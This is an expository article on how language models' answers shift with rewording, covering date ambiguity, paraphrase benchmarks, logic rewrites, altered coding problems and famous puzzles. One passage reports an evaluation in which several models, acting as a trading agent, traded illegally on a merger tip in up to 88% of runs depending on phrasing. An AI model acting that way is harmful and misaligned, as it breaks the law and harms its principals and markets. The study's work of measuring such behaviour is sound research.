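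The logical reading can't explain GPT-4.1's answers about Germany, though. The Nazis were in power on both 7 December and 12 December in the same twelve years, so "there was some such day" is equally true of both dates. Yet GPT-4.1 was much less likely to say that Germany's rulers were Nazis when the date was the 12th. The exam explanation predicts a drop like this, because Pearl Harbor made only the 7th famous. GPT-5 gave "yes" the same probability for both dates, which seems to count against this explanation, but it gave "yes" a much lower probability for the 4th, so the day affected its answers too. Different models may also go wrong for different reasons, in which case Gemini's reasoning about mammoths tells us little about GPT-4.1.

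### Mammoths and other extinct animals

Alexander's item led another LessWrong user to investigate the mammoth question in ChatGPT. In a follow-up post, this user reported that ChatGPT correctly answered "no" for nine other extinct animals, including the Japanese otter, last officially seen in 1979; Steller's sea cow, extinct since 1768; and *Myotragus*, a goat-like animal that died out around 2300 BC, a few centuries before the last mammoths. Replacing December with March made no difference.

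Sea cows lived through many Decembers, so the logical reading predicts "yes". The result seems to refute that reading, but the follow-up describes these as questions about "last December". If ChatGPT saw the word "last", the question was no longer ambiguous and the comparison with mammoths isn't fair.

A better test in the same post added only the word "mainland". When asked whether "mainland mammoths" were still alive in December, ChatGPT answered "no". Mainland mammoths had lived through Decembers too, so the answer under the logical reading would still be "yes". Under the ordinary reading, the correct answer is "no" with or without "mainland".

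The second author attributes ChatGPT's answers about mammoths to news coverage. A small population of mammoths survived on Wrangel Island, off the coast of Siberia, until about 4,000 years ago, and a search found over 100 news results about them. These articles often mention that mammoths were still alive when the Egyptians built the pyramids. A question that asks whether mammoths were "still alive" resembles this familiar claim, and adding "mainland" weakens the resemblance. This pattern matching explains why ChatGPT treated mammoths differently from sea cows. It can't fully explain the December questions, because there was no similar news coverage claiming that George Washington stayed in office longer than people thought.

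The second author claims more broadly that models are right about as often as the right answer is popular in text. The best evidence in the post is a set of questions from someone who needs stars for an art project. Asked whether an American flag would have 12 stars to cut out, ChatGPT said no, then yes for 13 and no for 14. The current flag has 50 stars, so the sensible answer is yes each time. If the question instead means a flag with exactly that many stars, the answer for 13 should be yes because of the first American flag. But 15 and 48 were also once official, and ChatGPT said no to both. Neither reading fits all the answers, but popularity does, because the 13-star flag is by far the best known of the old ones.

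Popularity is also an easy explanation to give after seeing an answer, because a search will find familiar text that could explain almost any answer. A stronger test would take a long list of extinct species and count how often articles describe each one as having survived longer than expected. The tester would use those counts to predict which species get a "yes" before asking the model.

### Priming and copied grammar

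Priming means that something mentioned earlier makes a related answer more likely. The second author asked ChatGPT which of Apollo, Vulcan, Ceres, Cupid and Venus an ancient Roman should turn to for help with fertility and motherly relations. ChatGPT chose Ceres. The author then asked the same question after a few sentences about working at NASA on the Magellan, DAVINCI+ and VERITAS missions and about the second planet from the Sun being a favourite. All three missions are to Venus, though the added sentences never name the planet. This time ChatGPT chose Venus. The author calls this "100% reliable" but doesn't give the number of runs.

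This test is cleaner than the mammoth one because the question stayed the same and nothing in the added sentences bears on it. But Venus isn't clearly a wrong answer. The Romans worshipped her as Venus Genetrix, Venus the mother, so the two goddesses may have been close in probability from the start, and a small change in the prompt would then be enough to switch the answer. The test also lacks a control, such as sentences of the same length about missions to Mars, which would show whether any talk of space has this effect.

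The follow-up also claims that ChatGPT's answers tend to copy the grammar of the question, which can lead to mistakes. The author gave ChatGPT two statements, that the Earth revolves around the Sun and that chameleons are mammals, and asked whether both were false. ChatGPT answered that they were, even in one run where its explanation labelled the statement about the Earth true. The proposed cause is that a model can't take back words it has already written. Once it has copied "Both statements are" from the question, "false" is the most natural continuation, since people seldom write "Both statements are, wait, only one is false".

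Changing the form of the answer can test this. ChatGPT often went wrong when asked whether "Black-capped" range more over Korea or China, a question that omits the bird's name. It answered as if the birds were chickadees, which live in North America, when only black-capped kingfishers fit. It always answered correctly when the author told it not to echo the question, and always incorrectly when told to avoid forms of the verb "be", which ruled out easy alternatives such as "are found in". Both results fit the claim. However, ChatGPT also often went wrong after writing "range over" without the "more", which the author admits may be a weakness in the theory. The instruction not to echo could also help by making the model attend to the question again.

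Copied grammar doesn't explain the December answers. A one-word reply has no grammar to copy, and "No, mammoths were not alive in December" would follow the question's wording as closely as a "yes" would. ChatGPT also tends to accept what a user takes for granted. For example, it named a third child for Francis Bacon, who had no children. But this tendency isn't enough to explain the December answers either. The phrase "still alive" implies that the animals were once alive, but the question about mainland mammoths implies this too, and it got a "no".

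### Failed replications and uncertain versions

One reader of the original post couldn't reproduce any of the answers with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. Another reader asked it about Alabama in June and got the reply that June 2025 was after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. In that reply, "June" meant the most recent June, as it would to a person.

The author replied that these readers had used the claude.ai website, which puts a long system prompt before the conversation. A system prompt is text from the developer that the model receives before the user's message, and this one includes the date. A model given the date can work out which June was the latest. The original tests used no system prompt, and without one, some of the questions did produce the strange answers on Claude, so the two sets of results don't conflict. The rest of the system prompt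 could also change the answers, so someone would have to run the same Claude model with and without the line containing the date to show that the date made the difference.

A model can correctly name the year it has been told and still use verb tenses that imply a different one. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models the current year in a system prompt, testing every year from 1900 to 2250. Three of the Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, named the given year correctly every time, but the year implied by their verb tenses matched it in only 0.6%, 1.1% and 53.3% of cases, respectively. The experiment didn't include questions that mention a month without a year, so it's unclear whether a model would interpret "in December" by the date it has been told or by the one its tenses imply.

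The two LessWrong posts also report different results for GPT-5. In the follow-up, GPT-5 correctly answered every question that GPT-4 had failed, apart from "Was I alive last year?" and one about whether brachiosauruses had died out by the Triassic period, which was before they existed. In the original post, GPT-5 was less likely than GPT-4.1 to give the human answer. The first author had set GPT-5 to minimal reasoning with no system prompt, while the second used the ordinary ChatGPT website. Either the reasoning setting or the system prompt could explain the different results. The second author was also sometimes unsure which model was answering, because ChatGPT could use GPT-4 or GPT-5 in a private browser window. The only way to find out was to ask it, and the author didn't ask every time.

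Nobody appears to have published results for the December questions on a model released in 2026. The existing answers show how certain models behaved in 2025, and current models may do better or worse.

### What one question can show

A single question can show that an effect exists. The original post gives the exact version of GPT-4.1, the prompts and the probabilities, which is enough to establish that a capable model does not always fill in a missing year as a person would.

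Single questions that users post can't show how common the effect is, because people share the answers that surprise them. Suppose 100,000 users each try one odd question. If models fail on one such question in 1,000, there will be 100 failures to share. If they fail on one in 10, there will be 10,000. In both cases readers will probably see only the funniest few dozen, so the posts would look much the same.

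A short run of correct answers is weak evidence too. Even if the nine extinct animals had been a random sample, a model that wrongly answered "yes" for 28% of all extinct species would have about a 5% chance ($0.72^9$) of getting all nine right. The model could easily be wrong about many extinct species besides mammoths.

A few more prompts would narrow down the cause. For example, a tester could ask GPT-4.1 whether any mammoths were alive "in December 2024". If it still answered yes, it would be wrong about mammoths, but a no would mean that it had the fact right and that the earlier mistake came from how it filled in the missing year.

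## Experiments that change the words and keep the meaning

A tester has to reword many questions to find out how common wording effects are. Jiang and colleagues did this in 2020 with models that fill in a missing word. They reworded incomplete factual statements and found that a model could miss a fact under one wording and supply it under another, so a wrong answer didn't prove that the model lacked the fact.

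Sclar and colleagues (2023) are quoted more often, but they changed the layout of prompts, such as spacing, capital letters and separators, and not the words. They found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between equivalent layouts. That figure is the most extreme result for one older open model, Llama 2 13B, and the scoring objection that Hua and colleagues raised may apply to it. Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrases. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), they collected over 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks and found that a different paraphrase could change which model performed best.

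### Changes of words and changes of grammar

A paraphrase can replace words, rearrange the sentence, or do both. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the example of "Do not postpone what you seek to do" and "Do not delay what you seek to accomplish", which differ in two words and have the same grammatical structure. "Avoid procrastination" means much the same but has a different structure and shares no words with either.

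A study in Wahle's thesis sorted rewordings of prompts by the type of linguistic change. It covered 120 tasks and five models, including Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, with 3.24 million combinations of prompt and example. Changes to vocabulary and word forms showed the most promise for improving results. Rewording the instructions raised scores by an average of 6.4% for writing titles, 6.3% for summarizing and 6.0% for completing texts. Because these gains come from rewordings that suited the task, they don't show how much an ordinary rewording can lower scores.

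Alkaeed compared word substitutions with changes to sentence structure in MedMCQA, a large set of multiple-choice medical questions. The models were GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three models adapted to medicine (BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT), all now old. Each condition used 100 questions. GPT-3.5's "response rate" fell from 99.2% on the original questions to 96.1% after word substitutions and 94.2% after structural changes. The other four models' rates followed the same order. In one example, a model diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease under the original wording and fluid on the lungs after a structural change.

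This is weak evidence that grammar matters more than vocabulary. The gap between the two kinds of change was 1.4 to 3.1 points, or about one to three questions in a hundred. The procedure for structural changes didn't isolate grammar, because it also swapped medical terms for related ones and made rearranging the sentence an optional last step. Some of the word substitutions also changed the meaning. One replaced "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it.

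It's also unclear what the response rate measures. The formula counts valid responses, but the same figures appear as accuracy in the paper's conclusion. The rate probably counts usable replies, because 99% accuracy would be very surprising for GPT-3.5 on questions like these. Either way, a loss of about five points doesn't support the abstract's claim that models "often break down" when the structure changes.

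*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using chains of statements about which objects are in front of or behind others. Reordering the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Also rewriting them in converse form, so that "the lamp is in front of the box" might become "the box is behind the lamp", lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5.

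The rewritten statements contain the same information, but the reader has to reverse some of the relations before combining them, which makes the problem harder for people too. Some of the drop may therefore come from this extra step, which a model would have to take even if it parsed every sentence correctly. Negation seems to add more difficulty. Qwen3.5-27B gave the same answer to two versions of a problem 75% of the time when the versions differed in syntax, and 60% of the time when one of them used negation.

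These results don't establish whether word choice or grammar matters more in general. Synonyms had the least effect in *PSF-Med*, which studied questions about medical images, but vocabulary was among the most influential factors in Wahle's study. One possible reason is that Wahle's study reworded the instructions for whole tasks. If a different verb in an instruction suggests a slightly different task, it can affect every answer, while a synonym in a single question affects only that question.

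### Accuracy on reworded test questions

In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) measured how much paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of two open 7-billion-parameter models. Each model answered about 300 science questions from ARC-Easy and 300 from the harder ARC-Challenge, first in the original wording and then in a paraphrase by the other model. The answer options stayed the same, and the temperature was zero.

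| Model answering | Questions | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | ARC-Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | ARC-Challenge | 75% | 69% |

The drops are 6 to 10 points. Some answers changed from wrong to right, but more changed from right to wrong.

How much of this drop is due to wording sensitivity depends on whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, which the automatic checks didn't test. A paraphrase passed if it contained some text, differed from the original and wasn't much shorter. Navarro Carranza read some of the paraphrases and found that a few had gained or lost information, and a question that has lost a detail may no longer have a clear answer. But if a paraphrase kept failing the checks, the program used the original question instead, which would make the measured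 drop too small.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues ran a much larger test in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, and 34 models answered all the versions. On average, a model's answer changed with the wording on 15 to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original questions, five did about the same, and one did better.

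The order of the models hardly changed, with rank correlations above 0.9 on every benchmark. In *Brittlebench*, a single kind of change to the questions altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases. Both results can be true because *Brittlebench* counts any swap between two models as a change of order, and one swap barely affects a correlation across 34 models whose average accuracy ranges from 24 to 87%.

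Lunardi and colleagues also found that more accurate models were more consistent across wordings among models with more than 15 billion parameters, but less consistent among smaller ones. They couldn't fully explain the result for small models. A likely cause is that the five worst models ignore the question and all choose the same option number every time, which would make them perfectly consistent across paraphrases. This would explain why they have practically the same accuracy on every benchmark, for example 22% on ARC-Challenge and 27% on OpenBookQA, even though they come from several developers.

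Other studies found smaller losses. In *Brittlebench*, GPT-4o wrote three kinds of paraphrase for questions from six benchmarks: one changed words, one changed grammar, and one followed no particular rule. Under the worst of the three, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points on average, six open Llama and Qwen models lost between 0 and 1.2, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 5.7. Every model lost more, 6 to 9 points, from typos, stray spaces and other damage to the words. *Say It Another Way* (2025) reports that paraphrasing changed the accuracy of nine small open models by less than 2.5 points, but several of these scored close to chance and had little accuracy to lose. Gemma 3 12B changed the most, falling from 56.7% to 54.3% on MMLU.

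The quality of the paraphrases may explain part of the difference from the ARC drops, since GPT-4o writes much better than a 7-billion-parameter model. *Brittlebench* suggests that a model's paraphrase may also make a question easier by putting it into standard language. People don't tidy their questions this way, so tests with model-written paraphrases could underestimate how much wording matters in ordinary use.

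### Decisions about insider trading and wet dogs

Many questions to a chatbot, including those that ask it to choose an action, have no answer key. Researchers can still measure how often the model chooses each action and whether a paraphrase changes those rates.

The largest swings appear in *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, a report by Aithos, a foundation that studies how reliably AI systems make decisions. It uses a scenario from an earlier study by Scheurer and colleagues, in which the model is a trading agent at a company facing bankruptcy. The model receives a tip about a coming merger and has to decide whether to trade on it, which would be illegal. Aithos compared 36 versions of the prompt that changed names, sentences, formatting or the whole text. It ran each version 300 times on each of seven models, at a temperature of 0.7.

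The rate of illegal trading varied strongly across formulations for Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 235B. Three of these models made no illegal trades under at least one formulation but traded illegally in 70 to 88% of runs under another. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 never traded illegally under any formulation.

The clearest result comes from changing only the company's name. Llama 3.3 traded illegally in 43% of runs when it worked for "Meridian Partners" and 88% when it worked for "Phoenix Asset Management". With 300 runs for each name, the 95% interval for the difference is about 39 to 52 points, so sampling variation can't explain it. The name doesn't affect whether the trade is legal, although "Phoenix" might suggest a story about a company rising from ruin.

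The full range of 0 to 88% is harder to interpret because some of the rewrites changed more than the phrasing. In the example Aithos printed, the agent's name changes from Alpha to Gekko, the name of the insider trader in the film *Wall Street*. The loss on the stock grows from 7 to 8%, and the tip now says the announcement will come tomorrow, a deadline that might change how a person acts too. Aithos shares the other formulations only on request, to keep them out of training data, so most readers can't check how many have similar problems.

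Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, found that rewording changed the models' answers much less. Their prompts ask whether to deal first with a person or animal at little risk or with an object about to be damaged. In one, it starts to rain on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour. The human raters always chose the object, while the models sometimes chose the person or animal.

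To test the effect of wording, Li and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrase all 285 prompts. It had to keep every physical fact, every number and the order of the two options, without adding any danger. Two other models then judged each paraphrase independently. A paraphrase was kept only if both agreed that it had the same meaning, kept the constraints of the task, was natural English and really changed the wording. This left 262 prompts, which four models each answered four times. The table gives the percentage of answers that put the person or animal first.

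| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to 0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | 2.1 (−4.8 to 9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.0 (−5.6 to 3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to 9.8) |

All four intervals include zero. The interval for Jev, which chooses between fixed options instead of writing a reply, is so wide that a drop of 20 points would be compatible with the data. The other three intervals rule out average shifts of more than about 9 points.

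When Li and colleagues changed the facts in ten scenes so that the person or animal was in greater danger than the object, the same four models put the person or animal first in 95 to 100% of answers, so they weren't ignoring the prompts.

### Why the two studies differ

The two studies measured different things. Aithos reported the spread over 36 versions of one scenario, which tends to grow with the number of versions. Li and colleagues reported the average change over 262 prompts, each reworded once, and large effects on single prompts can cancel out in an average. The same model could therefore produce both results.

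Li and colleagues ran every version four times, so they could check this by comparing disagreement between wordings with disagreement between repeats, as Faghih and colleagues did. But they report only average rates.

The checks on meaning also differed. Li and colleagues excluded any paraphrase that either judge rejected, while Aithos deliberately changed names and small figures, which it considered irrelevant to the decision. Changing a company name is a fair way to test whether irrelevant details affect the answer, but it's a different test from paraphrasing.

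How close a model is to choosing the other action matters too, since a small push changes few answers when one option is far ahead. The size of a push is easiest to compare in log-odds, where the odds of an action are its probability divided by the probability of not taking it. For Llama 3.3, the change of company name amounts to

$$\ln\frac{0.883}{0.117} - \ln\frac{0.430}{0.570} \approx 2.3,$$

which multiplies the odds of an illegal trade by ten. Now imagine a model that trades illegally once in 10,000 runs. The same push would raise this to about once in 1,000, and there would still be a 74% chance of seeing no illegal trades in 300 runs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 could thus be as sensitive to the company name as Llama without showing it. What their results do show is that they were far from trading illegally under all 36 formulations, which may matter more to someone who wants to use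 them.

How close the decisions were doesn't explain the stable averages in the other study, however. DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi each answered the original prompts four times and gave conflicting answers to over a third of them, so many of their decisions were close enough for a small influence to change. Either the paraphrases had very little effect, or they shifted answers in both directions and the shifts cancelled out.

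The models may also have improved. Aithos found that all nine kinds of change significantly affected DeepSeek V3.1, while Li and colleagues tested its successor, V4 Pro. But the two studies also used different scenarios, paraphrases and measures, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in results is due to the newer version. Running the 36 insider-trading formulations on V4 Pro would help isolate the effect of the model.

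### Larger models, newer models and reasoning

Larger models are often less sensitive to paraphrasing on questions with a correct answer. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that consistency across paraphrases typically rises with parameter count, though gaps remain. In *Brittlebench*, the loss from paraphrasing fell from 1.2 points for Qwen3 4B to 0.6 for the 8B model and 0.5 for the 32B model. For Llama 3.1, it was about zero at both 8 and 70 billion parameters.

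The strong correlation between accuracy and consistency that Lunardi and colleagues found among larger models is partly a result of arithmetic. If a model gets 95% of questions right under each of six wordings, it misses 5% under each. Even if it misses different questions each time, that is 30% in total, so it still answers at least 70% of the questions correctly under all six. A model with 60% accuracy under each wording might answer no question correctly under all six.

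Size helps less when a model gives a score or an estimate. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge a recorded attempt at a task against a written instruction. Within the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families, the larger models tended to be more sensitive to how the instruction was phrased. Kunievsky and Evans found that wording accounted for about the same share of the variation in numerical estimates in small and large models. A possible reason is that larger models favor the correct option on a multiple-choice test more strongly, whereas many nearby values can be defensible when the answer is a score from 1 to 10.

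*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* states that instability doesn't vanish with scale, and cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. Cao and colleagues measured that gap. The difference between their 45 points, or the 76 points for prompt layout, and the recent losses of 0 to 6 points doesn't show progress, because the older figures are worst cases over many prompts and the recent ones are averages over a few paraphrases.

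A fairer comparison is between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which came out about four months apart in 2025, on the same logic problems. Rewriting the statements lowered GPT-5's accuracy more (by 11.2 points, against 9.1 for GPT-4.1), but its answers to the two versions of a problem stayed consistent more often (agreement fell by 9.7 points, against 12.4). Models of similar age can differ more than this. In *Brittlebench*, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 15 times as much from paraphrasing as Claude Opus 4.5, which is only a few months newer.

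One might expect reasoning before answering to help, because the model could restate the question in its own words first. The results are mixed:

- Reasoning step by step reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss in *Brittlebench* only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. That test used typos, deleted words and extra spaces, not paraphrases.
- Lunardi and colleagues had models write out five lines of reasoning and take a majority vote. Accuracy usually rose by less than 3%, while consistency across paraphrases fell by about 7%.
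- In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to phrasing and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

Reasoning can make a model's answers to the same prompt much more repeatable. MiniMax M3, another model that Li and colleagues tested, made no conflicting choices on 25% of the original prompts with thinking switched off and on 84% when it could decide how long to think. With fewer close decisions, changes in wording should alter fewer answers. But this remains a prediction, because Li and colleagues ran the paraphrases only at each model's lowest thinking setting.

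Training on paraphrases has a clearer effect. *RoParQ* reports that small models trained to answer paraphrased questions consistently could match or exceed the consistency of much larger ones. Part of the problem may therefore be that models get too little practice with varied wordings.

### Memorised test questions

Benchmark questions are public, and many end up in training text. A model that has stored an answer with the original wording will do better on that wording than on a paraphrase, even if it interprets the paraphrase correctly. Navarro Carranza suggests this as one cause of the ARC drops, but didn't check whether the questions were in either model's training data.

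Lunardi and colleagues found that 28 of the 34 models they tested did worse on paraphrased MMLU questions. If the models were only unstable, and the original wording were no better than the paraphrases, paraphrasing would help about as often as it hurt. Something about the original wording must therefore favour the models. They may have memorised it, or paraphrasing may spoil some questions by dropping a detail or blurring a technical term.

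To look for memorisation, Lunardi and colleagues checked whether more models lost accuracy on older benchmarks, whose questions have had more time to get into training text. More models tended to lose accuracy on the older ones, but the correlation was weak (−0.33) and not statistically significant. The test had little chance of detecting memorisation even if it was common, because it compared only six benchmarks and all of them could have been in the training data. They date from 2017 to 2020, before any of the 34 models came out.

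Some drops are hard to explain by memorisation. A chain of statements about what is behind what has no well-known wording to memorise, yet rewriting such chains lowered the scores of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by about ten points. Conversely, Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 0.4 points when benchmarks that had been public for years were paraphrased, so its scores can't depend much on the exact phrasing of the questions. They could still depend on memory of the answer options, which Navarro Carranza and Lunardi and colleagues left unchanged, because a model may recognise a question from its options even when the rest is reworded. A better test would paraphrase questions written after the model's training data ends, since any resulting drop could not come from memorised phrasing.

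Familiar wording may also affect decisions. In the insider-trading test, all four models that broke the law did so more often under the published scenario than on average across the formulations. Aithos had expected the opposite, because developers could have trained their models to behave well in a well-known test. Aithos suggests that the models may have learned to imitate the behaviour described in the original paper, although the paper contains a marker string meant to keep it out of training data. It also suggests that the original wording may contain hints that people don't notice. Familiarity can't be the only influence, since Llama 3.3 traded illegally more often when the company was called "Phoenix Asset Management" (88% of runs) than under the original name, "WhiteStone Inc" (77%).

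## Experiments that change a word on which the answer depends

A model that ignores wording would pass a paraphrase test, because its answer would stay the same when the question was reworded. Researchers therefore also change a word on which the correct answer depends and check whether the model's answer changes too.

In 2022, Webson and Pavlick reported that misleading instructions worked about as well as good ones for the models of that time, which suggests that those models made little use of the instructions' meaning. Newer models do better, but how much better depends on whether the altered question resembles a famous one.

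### "Larger" and "smaller"

Swapping "larger" for "smaller" reverses the answer to a comparison. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" Half the prompts asked for the larger item and half for the smaller. The questions covered ten quantities, including city populations, mountain heights and the hotness of peppers. Few web pages compare any particular pair, so the models could rarely rely on a memorised answer.

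A model that overlooked the words "longer" and "shorter" would name the same river both times. Every pair that it got right under one wording it would get wrong under the other, so its two accuracies would be related by

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{smaller}} = 1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{larger}}$$

If it got 80% right when asked for the larger item, it would get 20% right when asked for the smaller, and 50% overall.

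Accuracy tended to drop when the question asked for the smaller item, but the gap shrank as models got larger and was negligible for Qwen3 32B. That model also scored above chance, so it can't have been ignoring the word. The smallest models got barely more than half of the comparisons right, and they may have overlooked the word, guessed, or chosen in some other way.

Lehmann and colleagues also asked each model for the figures themselves, such as the length of the Danube. Models would have scored substantially higher if they had simply compared their own figures. To find out what else influenced their choices, the researchers selected comparisons so that four factors varied independently: which item came first, which was more famous (judged by page views), which name was more closely associated with words like "longest", and whether the model's own figures put the two items in the right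 order. They measured the effect of each factor with a risk ratio:

$$RR = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{the factor favours the right answer})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{the factor favours the wrong answer})}$$

A ratio of 1 means no effect. The order of mention had a ratio of almost 2 for Qwen3 1.7B. A model would have a ratio of 2 if it were right 70% of the time when the right answer was in its preferred position and 35% of the time when it wasn't. Fame had ratios of about 1.1 to 1.25, and word association about 1.05 to 1.15. The models' own figures had a ratio of about 1.5 in the largest models, but in most small and mid-sized models they mattered less than the order of mention. Differences in knowledge can't explain the effects of order and fame, because the models' figures were right equally often whichever item came first or was more famous.

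A simple statistical formula using only these surface features predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own figures did. The larger models relied on their figures more when the two values were far apart and the figures were accurate, which is when comparing them is safest. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 points, although in some of the written reasoning they settled on an answer before mentioning any numbers.

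Putting the Nile before the Danube doesn't change the question, so the effect of order is oversensitivity. A model can therefore respond correctly to "smaller" and still be influenced by an irrelevant feature of the same sentence.

### "Max" and "min" in programming problems

A model can fall back on a well-known answer, as models may have done with Pearl Harbor in the December questions. Ismailov and Asanova (2025) looked for this in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, using 50 programming exercises from the website LeetCode. Six models wrote Python solutions: GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without thinking.

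The researchers altered each problem in up to ten steps, each of which built on the one before. They used three kinds of edit:

- **Deletion** removed 10% of the remaining tokens at each step.
- **Jargon** replaced an ordinary word with an obscure technical term.
- **A one-word change** altered what the problem asked for, as when "max" becomes "min".

Claude Sonnet 4 chose the new words for the last two. The researchers also varied the name of the function that the model had to write, using either the original name, which often describes the task, or the neutral name "solved".

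They then ran every program on the tests for the *original* problem. If "max" was changed to "min" and the program still passes these tests, this suggests that the model overlooked the change and solved the original problem. The table shows how often programs passed, with all models' results combined.

| Edit | Original function name | Neutral name |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
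| One-word change | 46% | 34% |

By the tenth one-word change, the rate was below 30% for most of the models without reasoning, and in the low 20s when the function had a neutral name. Reasoning didn't help. After one-word changes, the reasoning versions passed the original tests 1.6 points more often than the ordinary versions, a difference small enough to be chance. After jargon edits, they passed them 4 points more often.

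The 46% probably overestimates how often the models overlooked a change. If a function is still called something like "maxProfit" while the text asks for a minimum, the prompt contradicts itself, and the text could well be the part that is wrong. The 34% for neutral names avoids most of that problem. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some of the altered problems may also have had the same answers as the originals on the tests. For one-word changes, they asked Claude for a subtle substitution but didn't mention opposites, so many of the changes may have been much less drastic than "max" to "min".

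The remaining 54% is also a poor estimate of how often the models adapted. A program can fail the original tests because it solves the new problem or because it doesn't work at all. The models failed 8 to 15% of the problems even when they were unaltered. Tests written for each altered problem would distinguish these cases.

The jargon results are even weaker evidence of undersensitivity. One problem asks for the number of segments in a string, where a segment is an unbroken run of "non-space characters". Claude changed "characters" to "glyphs", "graphemes", "phonemes" and "morphemes", among others, and all six models kept splitting the string at its spaces. Ismailov and Asanova treat this as a failure to adapt, but splitting at spaces is still correct for glyphs, which are written symbols. A human programmer might also split at spaces for phonemes (speech sounds), since nothing in a string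 of text marks where they begin and end.

Deletion experiments give the clearest evidence that models remember the exercises. Ismailov and Asanova report that models still passed 85% of the time after 90% of the text was removed, although ten rounds of removing 10% of the remaining text would delete only about 65% of the original. Either way, a model that can write a correct program from such fragments must be recognising the exercise. The pass rate dropped to 65% with a neutral function name, which suggests that models often recognise the exercise by that name. Recognition helps when part of the text is missing, but it may also lead a model to repeat the remembered solution when a single changed word calls for a different one.

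### Famous puzzles made easy

Puzzles make it easier to see what the model got wrong, because a reader can check the answer without running a program. *Misguided Attention* (2024), by the GitHub user cpldcpu with contributions from other users, is a collection of slightly altered versions of well-known puzzles and thought experiments.

One of them is based on the puzzle of a farmer who has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. His boat holds only one of them besides himself. If he leaves them alone together, the wolf will eat the goat or the goat will eat the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings:

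1. He takes the goat over.
2. He returns alone.
3. He takes the wolf over.
4. He brings the goat back.
5. He takes the cabbage over.
6. He returns alone.
7. He takes the goat over again.

The altered version describes the same situation but asks only how the farmer can get the goat across without it being eaten. The answer is that he puts the goat in the boat and rows across. According to cpldcpu, every model tested instead gave a complicated solution to the original puzzle.

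The long solution isn't strictly wrong, since the goat does arrive safely, and a charitable reader might assume that the farmer also wants to keep his wolf and his cabbage. Another version has only a man and a sheep, who need to get to the other side in a boat with room for both, so there is no reason for more than one trip. Most models still described several trips, and some included steps to stop the man from eating the sheep.

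The early results are mostly brief remarks beside each puzzle. In the November 2024 edition, cpldcpu noted that only GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had solved a version of the trolley problem in which the five people on the track are already dead. No model had replied properly when asked to measure 4 litres with a 6-litre and a 12-litre jug, which is impossible because those jugs can only measure multiples of 6. But cpldcpu also reported steady improvement, especially after OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons before answering.

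Later scores are patchy. *Deepseek v3 0324*, a blog post by the software company Composio, reports that this DeepSeek model doubled its score on the collection and became the best non-reasoning model. Another user has since rewritten the code and rerun the collection on models up to GPT-5.2 Pro. In that unofficial test, Gemini 3 Flash came first, and DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning scored 50.1%, compared with 30.3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If those figures are right, models have improved a good deal, but some capable ones still got many of the puzzles wrong.

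These scores don't show whether a model could have solved the easy problem if it hadn't resembled a famous one. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) checked this with 97 well-known puzzles that they made trivial by changing as little text as possible. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The question is whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

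They can't. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to share a colour, the other two counts must be zero, so their difference must be zero. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and changes of 3 can't bring any of these to zero.

In the easy version there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now the purple and yellow ones can meet in 15 pairs, and all 47 chameleons end up maroon. Models that did well on the original puzzles did poorly on the easy ones, often because they reused steps from the harder solution.

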